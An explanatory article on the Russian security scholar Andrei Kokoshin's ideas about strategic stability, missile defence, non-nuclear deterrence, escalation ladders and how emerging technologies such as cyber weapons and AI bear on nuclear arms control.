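# Andrei Kokoshin on arms control and strategic dialogue covering emerging technologies

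## Who is Andrei Kokoshin, and what does he mean by strategic stability?

Andrei Afanasyevich Kokoshin (born 1945) is a Russian scholar of security policy and a former senior official. He worked on Soviet arms control in the 1980s, served as First Deputy Minister of Defence from 1992 to 1997, and in 1998 was Secretary of the Security Council, which advises the Russian president on defence and security. His main subject is strategic stability, which usually means a condition in which no nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Governments have mostly pursued it through arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way to verify compliance. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026, and any talks on a successor would have to settle which weapons and technologies to cover. Kokoshin has written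 on that question for some forty years, under very different governments.

### From electronics to the Security Council

Kokoshin came to nuclear strategy from engineering. HSE University's staff page, *Andrey Kokoshin*, lists a 1969 degree from the Bauman Moscow Higher Technical School, a higher doctorate in 1982 and full membership of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2006. He studied radio-electronic devices at Bauman, but his doctorate is in history. His writing reflects both fields, with long passages on Clausewitz and Soviet military thinkers followed by a sentence that could have come from a control-engineering textbook.

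In the Soviet period Kokoshin worked at the Institute for US and Canadian Studies, the Academy's research centre on North America. According to *Andrei Kokoshin*, a short biography from the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), he rose from scientific secretary to deputy director. As deputy director he supervised a laboratory for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling set up by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, the Academy vice-president in charge of defence questions. The laboratory built computer models of strategic stability and passed them to the General Staff, the Soviet military's central planning body. The account of the transfer comes from a newspaper tribute that two colleagues, V. Zolotarev and V. Potapov, published around Kokoshin's 75th birthday in October 2020. It is plausible, but it doesn't show that the planners changed anything because of the models.

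In April 1992 Kokoshin became First Deputy Minister of Defence of the new Russian state, and until August 1997 he oversaw much of its weapons development while defence budgets shrank. The programmes included the Topol-M intercontinental missile and long-range precision weapons with conventional warheads. His idea of non-nuclear deterrence, or deterring an attack by threatening serious damage without nuclear weapons, later relied on these precision weapons.

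As Secretary of the Security Council from March to September 1998, Kokoshin helped prepare the decisions on nuclear policy that the Council took that July. In *Вопросы стратегического ядерного и неядерного сдерживания в политике национальной безопасности России* (Kokoshin, 2024), an article on nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence in Russian policy, he recalls that under these decisions Russia would keep all three parts of its strategic forces (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers) and its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and would improve its warhead industry and early-warning system. He treats these decisions as the foundation of the present Russian deterrent, which may well be right, but he is judging his own work. According to the same article, he now heads the department of international security at Moscow State University's Faculty of World Politics and directs the Institute for Advanced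 Strategic Studies at HSE.

### The asymmetric response

Much of his later argument goes back to a dispute over missile defence. On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability. No defence then in prospect would have stopped a full Soviet attack, but if the United States struck first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, even an imperfect defence might have intercepted the few launched in retaliation. Podvig (2013), a working paper based on Soviet documents, points out that American intelligence reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

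Velikhov, Kokoshin and their colleagues argued that Moscow should make the American layered defence fail rather than build its own, because this would be cheaper. Their approach became the "asymmetric response". Faster-burning engines shorten the time that a rising missile is an easy target. A missile that rotates as it climbs spreads a laser's heat around its body. Decoys give the defence more objects to sort through, and anti-satellite weapons can attack the orbiting parts of the shield. Kokoshin wrote on measures against "space strike weapons" with Alexei Vassiliev and Mikhail Gerasyov, in a volume that also included a critique of "Star Wars" by the physicist Kosta Tsipis. *Space Weapons*, an article on anti-satellite and anti-missile systems, also concluded that the shield would be expensive and unreliable and that cheaper countermeasures were probably available.

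At first, however, the Soviet government approved two very large programmes on 15 July 1985, one for ground-based missile defences and one for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. Their stated goal was to develop the technical base for a multi-layered Soviet missile defence by 1995, in case the country needed one. An official commission chaired by Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig finds that such scepticism did not restrain the defence industry, which saw a chance to advance its own projects. Internal reports that recommended further research may have helped the industry make its case.

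The Soviet Union had no coordinated programme of countermeasures to SDI until after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Two days after the summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and industry for proposals to speed up the work, and the ministries brought their plans to the Defence Council in July 1987. Most of the projects used proven technology and cost relatively little. With these countermeasures as insurance, the leadership could stop making limits on SDI a condition for cutting arsenals, and it effectively did so at the Washington summit later that year.

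It is hard to say how much of this was Kokoshin's doing. A 2008 Russian book on the asymmetric response is subtitled "Velikhov, Kokoshin and others", and Potapov, of the birthday tribute, is one of its three authors. The documents fit a more modest account of the scientists' influence, in which they made a good argument early and lost, and Soviet leaders accepted it once they wanted arms reductions badly enough to need a reason not to fear SDI.

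The episode influenced his view of how large a nuclear arsenal needs to be. Kokoshin (2013), in *Политико-военные и военно-стратегические проблемы национальной безопасности России и международной безопасности*, a book on the military problems of Russian and international security, argues that a strategic balance does not require exact equality in delivery vehicles, warheads or the weight missiles can carry. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that, within certain limits, differences in arsenal size stop mattering. In *S – Strategic Stability*, Suslov (2020) writes that Moscow took a stricter view in practice through the 1990s and 2000s, treating any departure from rough numerical parity with the United States as a threat, mainly because parity marked Russia as a great power.

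In his 2024 article, Kokoshin writes that Soviet designers of the 1980s made their missiles meet many requirements for penetrating American defences, and that Russian industry used this work in the 1990s. He adds that it would still matter if the United States returned to space-based interceptors.

### The narrow meaning, and the treaties that used it

Washington and Moscow defined strategic stability in a joint statement of June 1990. Suslov quotes the central passage, in which the two sides said they would seek agreements that improve survivability, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and put strategic offences and defences into an appropriate relationship. These aims are linked because if a country's forces can survive an attack and still get through the attacker's defences, the attacker gains nothing by going first. The concept covers two countries, their strategic nuclear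 weapons and the defences against those weapons. *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell's comparison of Russian and American usage, starts from a similar baseline, in which there is no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them.

Few governments use the term so precisely. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that, at its loosest, "strategic stability" can mean a world in which states enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. Even the United States, which Carnegie considers the most consistent user of the term, used "stable", "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review without defining any of them.

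The bilateral treaties turned the narrow meaning of strategic stability into numerical limits. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on each side, and each government checked the other's compliance by satellite. The ABM Treaty of the same year limited missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. START I, in 1991, cut the arsenals and required both sides to exchange data on their forces and admit inspectors to their bases. New START was signed in 2010 and entered into force in February 2011, according to Russia in Global Affairs. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers). Each side could inspect the other's territory up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged full data on their forces every six months and notified each other of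 changes in between. Such limits can also affect the incentive to attack. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten eliminates more warheads than it uses, but fewer if the missile carries only one. From the eve of START I to the New START years, the ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles fell from about 5:1 to 2:1, and the share of weapons with increased survivability rose from 30–40 per cent to 60–70 per cent.

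### Stability as a barrier

Kokoshin writes in the 2013 book that the main aspect of stability is the presence of "a certain potential barrier", a passage that three retired generals, including a former Chief of the General Staff, single out in their preface. The term comes from physics. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push, but a push that carries it over the rim leaves it somewhere else. Kokoshin's ball is the "supersystem" formed by the opposing strategic forces. Inside the bowl, the two sides deal with each other as states do in peacetime, but beyond the rim a different, military logic takes over and leads towards nuclear war.

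Kokoshin uses this picture to distinguish two words that, he says, once described the same thing. Equilibrium refers to quantities, while stability refers to the quality of an equilibrium, which can be steady or unsteady. Two equal arsenals of vulnerable missiles that each carry many warheads are numerically balanced, but in a crisis each owner would still feel pressure to fire first. Unequal arsenals are safer if both can survive an attack. Up to this point his view matches the 1990 statement, and the asymmetric response follows from the ideas they share.

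They part over what can push the ball. The 1990 statement is concerned with a decision, that of a leader who sees an advantage in striking first. A barrier can also give way when nobody has made such a decision. In the same book Kokoshin names four sources of accidental nuclear war:

- technical faults in early-warning systems and in the control of nuclear weapons;
- badly designed flows of information to the people who decide;
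- human misjudgement of the situation after a wrong reading of the data;
- slips or breakdowns by people who are exhausted or ill.

He thinks combinations of these are the most dangerous, and he describes a "strategic resonance" in which unintended actions on both sides combine to cause a war that neither wanted. Some of his remedies are steps a country would take on its own and would never appear in a treaty. For instance, he wants regular drills for the head of state and the person who would take over if the head of state could not act.

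The same concern explains Kokoshin's interest in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis in the Context of Strategic Stability*, his paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, treats crisis management as part of the stability problem. His 2013 book explains why. Both sides raised the readiness of their forces during the crisis, which made military sense and sent a political signal but also made accidental or unauthorised use more likely. He observes that safeguards against such use generally work better when tension is low.

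His account also covers more kinds of weapons and more countries. In the 1980s he and General Valentin Larionov modelled stability between conventional armies, and a chapter of the 2013 book deals with how general-purpose forces affect strategic stability. In the foreword to *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Past and Present*, a Belfer Center paper by Kokoshin from June 2011, the political scientist Graham Allison mentions the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programmes and Pakistan's instability. He also mentions the technical dangers of missile defences, the disabling of early-warning or navigation systems, and research breakthroughs that devalue existing nuclear weapons. By 2024 Kokoshin was adding military activity in space and cyberspace. He also wanted planners to weigh how every show of force, such as a missile test or a bomber flight, would affect regional stability as well as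 the system as a whole.

Official Russian usage is broad in a different way. McDowell points out that the 2010 Military Doctrine puts undermining strategic stability in the same clause as attempts to destabilise individual states and regions, probably a reference to the "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. Under Kokoshin's definition, a change of government abroad would affect strategic stability only if it made nuclear war more likely. His concept, at least as he stated it in 2013, is therefore broader than the American one but more tightly defined than his own government's.

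A broad definition of strategic stability is harder to use in negotiations. Under the 1990 wording, negotiators can look at whether forces can survive and whether anyone gains by striking first. But there is no agreed unit for the height of a barrier, and faulty information flows are much harder to inspect than missile silos. One Russian school of thought rejects any extension of the term because it holds that strategic stability derives from nuclear deterrence between Russia and the United States and does not work in a multilateral setting. However, Suslov, who takes the 1990 statement as his starting point, concluded in 2020 that it was quickly becoming outdated, because states can now do strategic damage by means that limits on nuclear forces don't cover, including cyber technologies.

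## Which new technologies does he think affect nuclear stability, and how?

Analysts can estimate how many warheads would reach their targets if a country retaliated after a surprise attack. Kokoshin's barrier depends partly on this number, although nobody can measure the height of the barrier itself. In his 2024 article on deterrence, Kokoshin borrows a method for making the estimate from the nuclear physicist Yuri Trutnev. The method gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that a new technology "affects stability".

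### Trutnev's three quantities

According to Trutnev, the size of the arsenal a country needs depends on three quantities:

- the total explosive yield of its warheads, which must be enough to do unacceptable damage;
- the share of its retaliatory forces that survives the enemy's first strike;
- the share of those survivors that gets through the enemy's missile, space and air defences.

Kokoshin gives no figures, but suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 1,000 warheads of equal yield, 20 per cent of them survive a first strike, and 80 per cent of the survivors penetrate the defences. Then 160 arrive. Because the two shares multiply, halving either one reduces that number to 80, and halving both reduces it to 40. A rival that improves both its offensive missiles and its defences is therefore more worrying than one that improves only one of them.

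It is harder to judge whether 40 warheads would be enough. Kokoshin agrees with specialists who complain that nobody has scientific criteria for "unacceptable" damage. He prefers the wording of Russia's 2010 Military Doctrine, which requires the forces to be able to inflict a set level of damage under any conditions, and he wants planners to count the medical, biological and climatic after-effects too. He also thinks the answer depends on the psychology of the opposing leaders, which is very hard to establish. Planners can therefore use the arithmetic to tell whether a technology strengthens or weakens retaliation, but not to determine at what point an enemy would be tempted to strike.

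The example so far assumes that the country waits for the attack to land. In a launch under attack, it fires after warning of the strike but before the warheads arrive. Kokoshin writes that Russia's silo-based missiles can launch within tens of seconds. He measures the early-warning system's contribution as the number of warheads launched this way minus the number left for a later retaliation. If 700 are launched instead of 200, early warning has added 500. With the same 80 per cent getting through, 560 arrive instead of 160. Perfect decoys would raise the 160 only to 200.

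That makes warning radars and satellites both extremely valuable and dangerous. In 2013 Kokoshin listed technical faults in early-warning systems among the causes of accidental war. In the 2024 article he asks for a system that guarantees reliable information under any conditions, but he doesn't describe a real one that does. He also doesn't weigh the 500 extra warheads against the chance of launching them by mistake, although his earlier work gave him good reason to.

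### Missile defence, and whether limits on it still matter

Missile defence affects the share of missiles that get through. Kokoshin writes that all Russian intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles carry equipment for overcoming it and can therefore penetrate any existing or prospective American defence, even in the worst conditions. If this is literally true, the share stays high whatever Washington builds, and a treaty limiting American defences would gain Russia very little. Yet he also takes seriously a possible American return to space-based defence. He doesn't address this tension, but he could answer it in several ways.

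One answer is that the missiles get through only because Russia keeps improving them. Kokoshin says that work on penetration equipment is continuing. The Belfer Center's page for his 2011 paper credits him with a comprehensive statement of the Russian argument that, as defences develop, Russia must further modernise its offensive forces or lose a capability it now has. Limiting defences would then spare both sides a round of the arms race, even if Russia were sure to win it. *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) describes such a round, in which unlimited American missile defence prompted Russia to develop new nuclear delivery vehicles, and the United States then cited those vehicles to justify developing its own arsenal. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019) makes the general point that deterrence without negotiated limits feeds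 an endless arms race.

Another answer is that a fixed percentage poorly describes a defence with a limited stock of interceptors, which can stop only a certain number of warheads before it runs out. The table, again with invented figures, compares a defence that always stops 20 per cent of warheads with one that can stop at most 100.

| Warheads launched | Arriving if the defence stops 20 per cent | Arriving if the defence stops 100 |
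|---|---|---|
| 700 (launch under attack) | 560 | 600 |
| 200 (retaliation after a first strike) | 160 | 100 |
| 100 (retaliation after a more effective first strike) | 80 | 0 |

The second kind of defence is decisive against the few missiles left after a first strike, though it barely matters against a full launch. The Soviets had this worry about SDI, and it is a sound reason to limit defences. But it is an awkward argument for Kokoshin, because he also says that improvements over the past 10 to 12 years, including hard-to-find mobile launchers, hardened silos and quieter submarines, have made a disarming strike on Russia pointless. If he is right about those improvements, a first strike would never leave Russia with only a few missiles.

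A third answer is that a missile defence can do harm merely because leaders believe it works. Kokoshin writes that deterrence works largely through information and psychology. An American president who trusted a shield might take risks in a crisis that its real performance didn't justify. *Innovation Mirage* (Istomin, 2022) makes a similar argument about new weapons in general. It argues that they make war more likely mainly because states come to disagree about who is stronger, expect too much from superior quality, or fear that their chance to act is slipping away, and that the weapons' technical features matter much less. Istomin tested this on European wars from the late eighteenth to the mid-twentieth century and on the superpower crises of the Cold War, and found that significant technological change preceded every large-scale clash. This pattern may overstate the effect of technology,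 since rivalry between great powers can produce both the new weapons and the wars. But the argument suits missile defence well, because nobody has seen how one would perform against a full nuclear attack.

This third answer is probably the best, and it changes how to read Kokoshin's original claim. He recommends shows of force, which he calls "strategic gestures", to give professional observers abroad the picture of Russian strength that Moscow wants them to have. He insists that the gestures rest on real technical results. But when a former Security Council secretary writes that Russian missiles will beat any defence, he is making such a gesture himself. Kokoshin cites the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces to show that the missiles carry penetration equipment, but he offers no evidence about how it would work against defences that don't yet exist.

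He views Russia's own missile defence more favourably. He writes that the system around Moscow should protect the political and military command from limited strikes and give it more time to decide on a response. Extra time to decide is good for stability by almost any definition, but an American official could use the same argument to defend a limited system around Washington.

### Long-range conventional weapons

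Kokoshin discusses long-range conventional weapons mostly as a deterrent for Russia. He recalls in the 2024 article that specialists had noticed by the early 1980s that conventional weapons were becoming more accurate and more powerful, and so were approaching the effect of low-yield nuclear weapons. He worked on the implications while in office in the 1990s, and in 2003 he published the idea as "pre-nuclear deterrence". In 2014 the government added non-nuclear deterrence to the Military Doctrine. The weapons he has in mind include two air-launched cruise missiles, the Kh-555 and the longer-range Kh-101.

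Russia would make the threat he describes late in a crisis, after fighting has begun. It would warn the enemy that it may strike not only the forces engaged against it but also other targets of high value to the enemy's security. He thinks Moscow should present the threat politically as a last warning before it selectively uses nuclear warheads of relatively low yield. This would give the enemy one more chance to stop and give Russian leaders an option between accepting defeat and using a nuclear weapon.

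In their preface to Kokoshin's 2013 book, the three retired generals stress the related purpose of denying the opponent "escalation dominance". A state has escalation dominance when it can raise the level of violence knowing that the other side has no good reply at the new level. If Russia could answer a large conventional attack only with nuclear weapons, an opponent might doubt that it would use them, whereas a threat to reply with long-range conventional weapons is more credible.

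It is arguable whether this makes nuclear war less likely. An extra step before nuclear use gives both sides time, but Kokoshin's step also warns the opponent that nuclear use comes next. An opponent who believes the warning may back down, or may decide to attack Russia's nuclear forces first. Kokoshin admits that creating the right conditions for non-nuclear deterrence is in many respects much harder than nuclear deterrence, and he wants officials and officers to work through a large number of scenarios, partly with computer models. He also says that Russian forces have convincingly demonstrated these weapons in Syria and Ukraine. Their use there helps to show that they work, but it may also make them less effective as a final warning, because a missile that Russia fires throughout an ordinary campaign doesn't stand out.

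In Kokoshin's view, non-nuclear deterrence also depends on information, even more than nuclear deterrence does. A conventional warhead has to hit almost exactly the right spot, so the forces need up-to-date reconnaissance, targeting data, precise maps, communications relays and satellite navigation. Much of this equipment, including GLONASS, the Russian counterpart of GPS, also serves civilians. An enemy could weaken the threat by disrupting the satellites, without shooting down any missiles.

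He says much less about the danger that other countries' conventional weapons pose to Russia's nuclear forces. He lists enemy strategic cruise missiles among the things that Russia's mobile launchers must evade, but doesn't say whether he means nuclear or conventional ones. Stefanovich says more directly that conventional weapons are coming close to nuclear ones in the strategic tasks they can perform, though not in destructive power. In Trutnev's terms, an attacker with enough accurate conventional missiles could lower the share of forces that survives a first strike, even without using nuclear weapons.

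### Space and cyberspace

In the 2024 article, Kokoshin mentions cyberspace only briefly as a new dimension of stability, but he gives some detail on space. Russia has a network that tracks objects in orbit, including foreign reconnaissance satellites. If missile crews know when a satellite will pass, they can camouflage or move their mobile launchers, so more launchers should survive an attack. This implies, though he doesn't say so, that an enemy with many more satellites would leave the crews fewer gaps between passes in which to move. Interceptors based in space would reduce the share of surviving missiles that reach their targets.

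In *On Some Methodological Issues of the Study of Wars*, published in a Russian philosophy journal in 2020, Kokoshin reports that, by many estimates, anti-satellite weapons are entering a new stage, and that some types leave no cloud of debris because they do not smash their target. Such weapons could reduce the danger of an attack to the attacker's own satellites. Stefanovich considers the greatest threat in this area to be strikes on the systems that control nuclear forces, on the ground and in space. A state that loses such a system during a conventional war may not be able to tell whether the enemy wanted to win a battle or was preparing a disarming strike.

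Cyberattacks could change the result in Trutnev's scheme by disrupting early warning, although they have no obvious place in it because they destroy no warheads. In the example, an attack that blinded the warning network at the right moment would cut the launch from 700 warheads to 200. Worse, an attack that fed the network false data could cause a launch when nobody had fired anything.

Kokoshin doesn't make this argument, but his 2020 article collects reasons, largely from American research, to think that conflict in cyberspace is hard to control. Cyber operations often cost less than their conventional equivalents, so fairly small states can mount them on a large scale, and criminal and terrorist groups will probably play a growing part. The risk of unintended damage is higher than with conventional weapons. Because the source of an attack is hard to identify, a government may also retaliate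 without knowing exactly who attacked it. He was writing about war in general, but these dangers resemble the accidents and misreadings that worried him in 2013, and they extend easily to nuclear forces.

### Artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons

The 2020 article also contains Kokoshin's clearest statement on artificial intelligence, though a brief one. He writes that AI could play an enormous, almost revolutionary part in both civilian and military affairs, but he cautions that the field has advanced in waves since the late 1950s and that the current third wave has again brought very optimistic forecasts. He worries that AI could make it extremely hard for people to keep reliable control of weapons, especially fully autonomous systems that find and strike targets themselves. He also notes that AI can be used in both cyberattacks and information campaigns. He submitted the article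 in April 2019, before nearly all of today's AI systems existed, and it does not connect AI with nuclear weapons.

His 2024 article on deterrence doesn't mention AI. This is a little surprising, because he supervised an AI and modelling laboratory in the 1980s and Russian officials had since taken up the subject. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, record that Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, made AI a priority of its next long-term arms programme in 2021, and approved a concept for military use of AI in 2022. The omission may only reflect his topic, which was missiles and their use as threats. Stefanovich, however, expects AI to help analyse data from early-warning systems and other sensors, and warns that it can blur human responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. If Stefanovich is right, Kokoshin's worry about human control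 would apply to the warning network at least as much as to autonomous weapons, because launch under attack leaves so little time to question a computer's output.

Neither article discusses hypersonic weapons. Kokoshin comes closest in 2024, when he quotes President Putin's boast that some Russian strategic weapons are years or even decades ahead of their foreign counterparts, but he doesn't say which weapons Putin meant.

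In *The Role of Hypersonic Weapons in Russian Military Strategy*, McDermott (2022) connects Russia's build-up of high-precision weapons with the "pre-nuclear" deterrence of the 2014 doctrine. He attributes the leadership's enthusiasm for hypersonic systems to the claim that they can overcome any foreign missile defence. Both themes also appear in Kokoshin's article, but McDermott is explaining the Russian government's choices, not Kokoshin's opinions.

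Kokoshin's general ideas also don't settle what he should think about hypersonic weapons. Russian hypersonic missiles could raise the share of warheads that gets through American defences. Conventional versions could also postpone nuclear use, as Stefanovich argues, which is close to the purpose of Kokoshin's last warning. Stefanovich judges that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilising than not, though he is a Russian analyst assessing Russian weapons. He also expects that the United States may eventually have far more of them. Fast American missiles aimed at Russian launchers or command posts could leave less time for a launch under attack, and the number of warheads in the example would then begin to drop from 700 back towards 200.

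## What talks and confidence-building measures has he proposed?

Most of the steps Kokoshin recommends would give leaders and officers better information or more time to use it. They are mainly confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and regular contacts, which make it less likely that one side misreads the other. Few of them would limit weapons. His earlier work focuses on channels between governments, but by 2024 he was writing more about signals that Russia should send on its own.

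### Hotlines and self-inspection

Kokoshin's 2011 paper for the Belfer Center is relevant to what talks would have to cover. In his foreword, Graham Allison summarises its argument that Russian policymakers think offence and defence are inseparable, whereas many in Washington treat American offence and defence as separate subjects. For Russians who reason this way, American officials' promise that the missile defences planned for Europe would not target Russia's strategic forces changes nothing, because the defences could still grow. A political commitment is therefore too weak, and Moscow would want limits on the defences themselves.

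His 2012 paper on the Cuban Missile Crisis discusses a simpler arrangement, the direct line that Moscow and Washington set up after the crisis. He values it because it reduces distortion, lets the two leaders negotiate directly and saves time. The line can be used in a crisis over any weapon, and because it only carries information, there is no compliance to check.

Kokoshin had studied how Moscow and Washington exchanged messages in 1962. The most important went between Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. Kennedy also met or spoke by telephone with Georgii Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer in Washington, 31 times between May 1961 and December 1962. The State Department, the Soviet foreign minister and Bolshakov's service all disliked the Bolshakov channel. Kokoshin stresses that messages had to arrive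 quickly and complete, without go-betweens adding their own guesses.

He concludes that the channels worked more or less optimally. That seems right for the bargaining that ended the crisis, but Soviet officials had also used various channels to insist that they were sending only "defensive" weapons to Cuba. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko repeated this in Washington on 18 October, four days after American aircraft had photographed the launch sites. A hotline would have carried the same assurance faster. The Americans knew it was false because they had the photographs, and a measure that consists only of talk provides no such evidence.

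Verification can also do political harm. American forces inspected the ships that carried the Soviet missiles home from Cuba, and the Soviet military found this humiliating. Kokoshin attributes the rapid growth of Soviet intercontinental forces afterwards to "the syndrome of the Cuban missile crisis". The reciprocal inspections under START I and New START were presumably easier to accept than these one-sided ones.

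In the 2013 book he proposes that the leaders and high command of every nuclear power keep testing whatever could start a war by accident, including procedures, staff, equipment and especially the systems in which people and machines work together. Each country could do this without a partner. Other governments would have to take the results on trust, although every nuclear power has its own reasons to avoid an accidental launch.

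In the same book's preface, three generals fully support Kokoshin's position that Russia must under no circumstances give up its non-strategic (shorter-range) nuclear weapons. That position rules out a treaty abolishing these weapons, but not necessarily a limit on their number or an exchange of data about them.

### The escalation ladder

In *Вопросы прикладной теории войны*, a 2018 book on the applied theory of war, Kokoshin complained that research on war and peace relies on too rational a picture of war. He also adapted the American strategist Herman Kahn's 44-rung escalation ladder into ten steps from a crisis to a strategic nuclear exchange. Reach (2022), in *Escalation and Deescalation of Crises, Armed Conflicts, and Wars*, a review for the NATO Defense College, describes a later, 17-rung version. Kokoshin published it in a short 2021 book with three retired officers: Yuri Baluyevsky,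 a former Chief of the General Staff; Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of the Strategic Missile Forces; and Alexander Shlyakhturov, a former head of military intelligence.

The book is about escalation control, or keeping a conflict from growing beyond what its parties can manage. It defines many rungs of the escalation ladder partly by what the two sides still leave alone, as this selection shows.

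| Rung | What happens | What the sides still spare or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Political crisis with more exercises, flights by strike aircraft along borders and warships showing the flag | Any combat |
| 6 | Local conventional war, with cyber operations against the forces fighting in it | Government systems, strategic nuclear forces, early warning, civilian infrastructure |
| 8 | Limited conventional war with attacks on spacecraft | Early-warning satellites |
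| 9 | Large conventional war, with cyberattacks on military targets anywhere | Large cities, chemical plants, nuclear power stations |
| 14 | Demonstration nuclear explosion in a desert area | People, forces, economic infrastructure |
| 16 | Strategic nuclear strikes on the enemy's forces | Civilians and key economic infrastructure, as far as possible |

The right-hand column could serve as an agenda for talks. Two governments might promise, for instance, to leave early-warning satellites alone even while shooting at other satellites in a war. This is an inference, however, as the ladder is presented only as a description of how a war might grow.

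They do recommend constant contacts between professional officers of the two armed forces at various levels, starting with the Chief of the Russian General Staff and the Chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. They worry that a few seemingly small events might coincide and start a war, as with the "strategic resonance" of the 2013 book. The officers could discuss any weapon and would not have to sign anything. Such contacts are cheap, and they involve people who know what a given troop movement normally means. But either government can stop taking calls when relations sour.

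*Стабильная стратегичность*, a more recent article in Russia in Global Affairs, argues that rivals need legally binding restrictions to coexist peacefully in the long term, because understanding each other's real red lines and not crossing them is not enough.

Kokoshin and his co-authors stress early contact because they doubt that anyone could stop escalation later. In a regional war between great powers, they expect neither side to admit defeat, so both would move towards the nuclear threshold. They note that many experts think any nuclear use would inevitably lead to a massive exchange. A nuclear crisis could also arise abruptly, without passing through the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. This pessimism is somewhat at odds with the last warning that Kokoshin wants Russia to be able to give before it selectively uses low-yield warheads. If limited nuclear use can't stay limited, carrying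 out that threat could destroy Russia as well. He could reply that this danger is why an opponent would heed the warning, but the opponent would also have to believe that Russian leaders would take the risk.

### Rules for things that inspectors can't count

The sixth rung shows how hard it would be to write rules for cyberspace. At that stage, cyber operations are supposed to affect only the forces doing the fighting. But some aircraft and launchers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. According to the book, experts commonly hold that nobody can tell a cyber operation against non-strategic nuclear forces from one against conventional forces that use similar platforms. A state could therefore sincerely promise not to hack the other side's nuclear forces and still appear to break that promise.

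Verification would be harder still. Satellites and inspectors can check limits on missiles because a government that wants to cheat on a large scale has to build and hide large objects. Software has no fixed number of copies to count. An update could change a program within hours of an inspection without the inspector knowing, and a state that opened its command software to inspection would show a rival where to attack it. Even with full access to an AI system, an inspector couldn't reliably predict how it would behave in a new kind of crisis. Banning only the dangerous systems wouldn't help much either, because the same image-analysis program could help a warning centre reject a false alarm or help an attacker find mobile launchers.

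Kokoshin appears to have made no specific proposal on military AI, such as a ban, a duty to notify or a programme of expert talks. His 2013 advice to keep testing human-machine systems would cover an AI tool in a warning centre, but he was writing about preventing accidental war in general.

Treaties on ordinary nuclear forces might help indirectly. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are more confident in their second-strike capabilities (their ability to retaliate after an attack) are less likely to integrate AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more likely. He presents this as a provisional judgement at an early stage of the technology. If he is right, an agreement that kept missiles and submarines survivable would weaken one motive for handing urgent decisions to machines, and inspectors would only have to count the missiles. It would have less effect on governments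 that adopt risky systems for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind.

### Strategic gestures

In the 2024 article, Kokoshin treats escalation control as a task for diplomats as well as generals. He wants Russia's defence plan to include measured shows of force to keep the other side alert. He calls these "strategic gestures", a term he takes from the Soviet military theorist Alexander Svechin. His examples include missile tests, bomber flights and exercises by the strategic nuclear forces. Missile submarines could also show that they can operate in waters that are hard to navigate and where an enemy would struggle to find them. Before choosing a gesture, he argues, planners should understand how the opponent makes decisions and how its leaders think, and weigh the gesture's effect on stability.

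This last requirement is the main restraint in the scheme, but it is weak because Russian officials would make the assessment themselves, and the receiving government might see the same event differently. Kokoshin's own historical work contains an example. Before the 1962 crisis, American forces held large, explicitly anti-Cuban exercises, which gave Havana and Moscow one more reason to expect the invasion that the Soviet missiles were meant to deter. The Soviet Union disguised the operation that brought the missiles to Cuba as a strategic exercise.

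According to Reach, the 2021 book discusses a more recent case, an American exercise in early 2020 in which the two sides in an imagined European war exchanged low-yield nuclear weapons. The book suggests that the Americans were working through procedures for using the W76-2, a low-yield warhead already on Trident submarines. That may have been a fair reading, but if experienced Russian officers see an American exercise as preparation for nuclear use, American officers will probably interpret Russian exercises the same way.

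Kokoshin puts more frequent exercises and flights along borders on the third rung of his ladder, an escalating political crisis, so a flight that would go unnoticed in a quiet month could make a tense one worse. He also wrote in 2013 that both superpowers had at times resorted to nuclear blackmail, and that this had generally intensified the confrontation. He would presumably distinguish a measured gesture from blackmail, but the difference is clearer to the government making the gesture than to the one watching it.

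Some gestures are still compatible with confidence-building if their effect doesn't depend on surprise. If Russia announces a missile test a day in advance, the test still shows that the missile works. An exercise can impress invited foreign observers. Submarine patrols are more difficult because revealing a submarine's position would defeat the purpose, so Russia could disclose the patrol only afterwards. Kokoshin doesn't ask for advance notice in any of these cases. He also doesn't repeat the 2021 call for constant contact between the two high commands, although an American general watching Russian bombers would have good reason to want it.

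### Talks with Washington as a single package

In the 2024 article, Kokoshin is also much less enthusiastic about negotiation than in his earlier work. He cites President Putin's address to the Russian parliament on 29 February 2024. Putin called American statements of interest in strategic stability talks "demagoguery", saying that Washington was at the same time trying to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia on the battlefield. He said that if the West wanted to discuss security and stability, the talks must cover, as a single whole, everything that affects Russia's national interests and directly bears on its security. These remarks concerned the Biden administration, and the journal accepted the article in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office.

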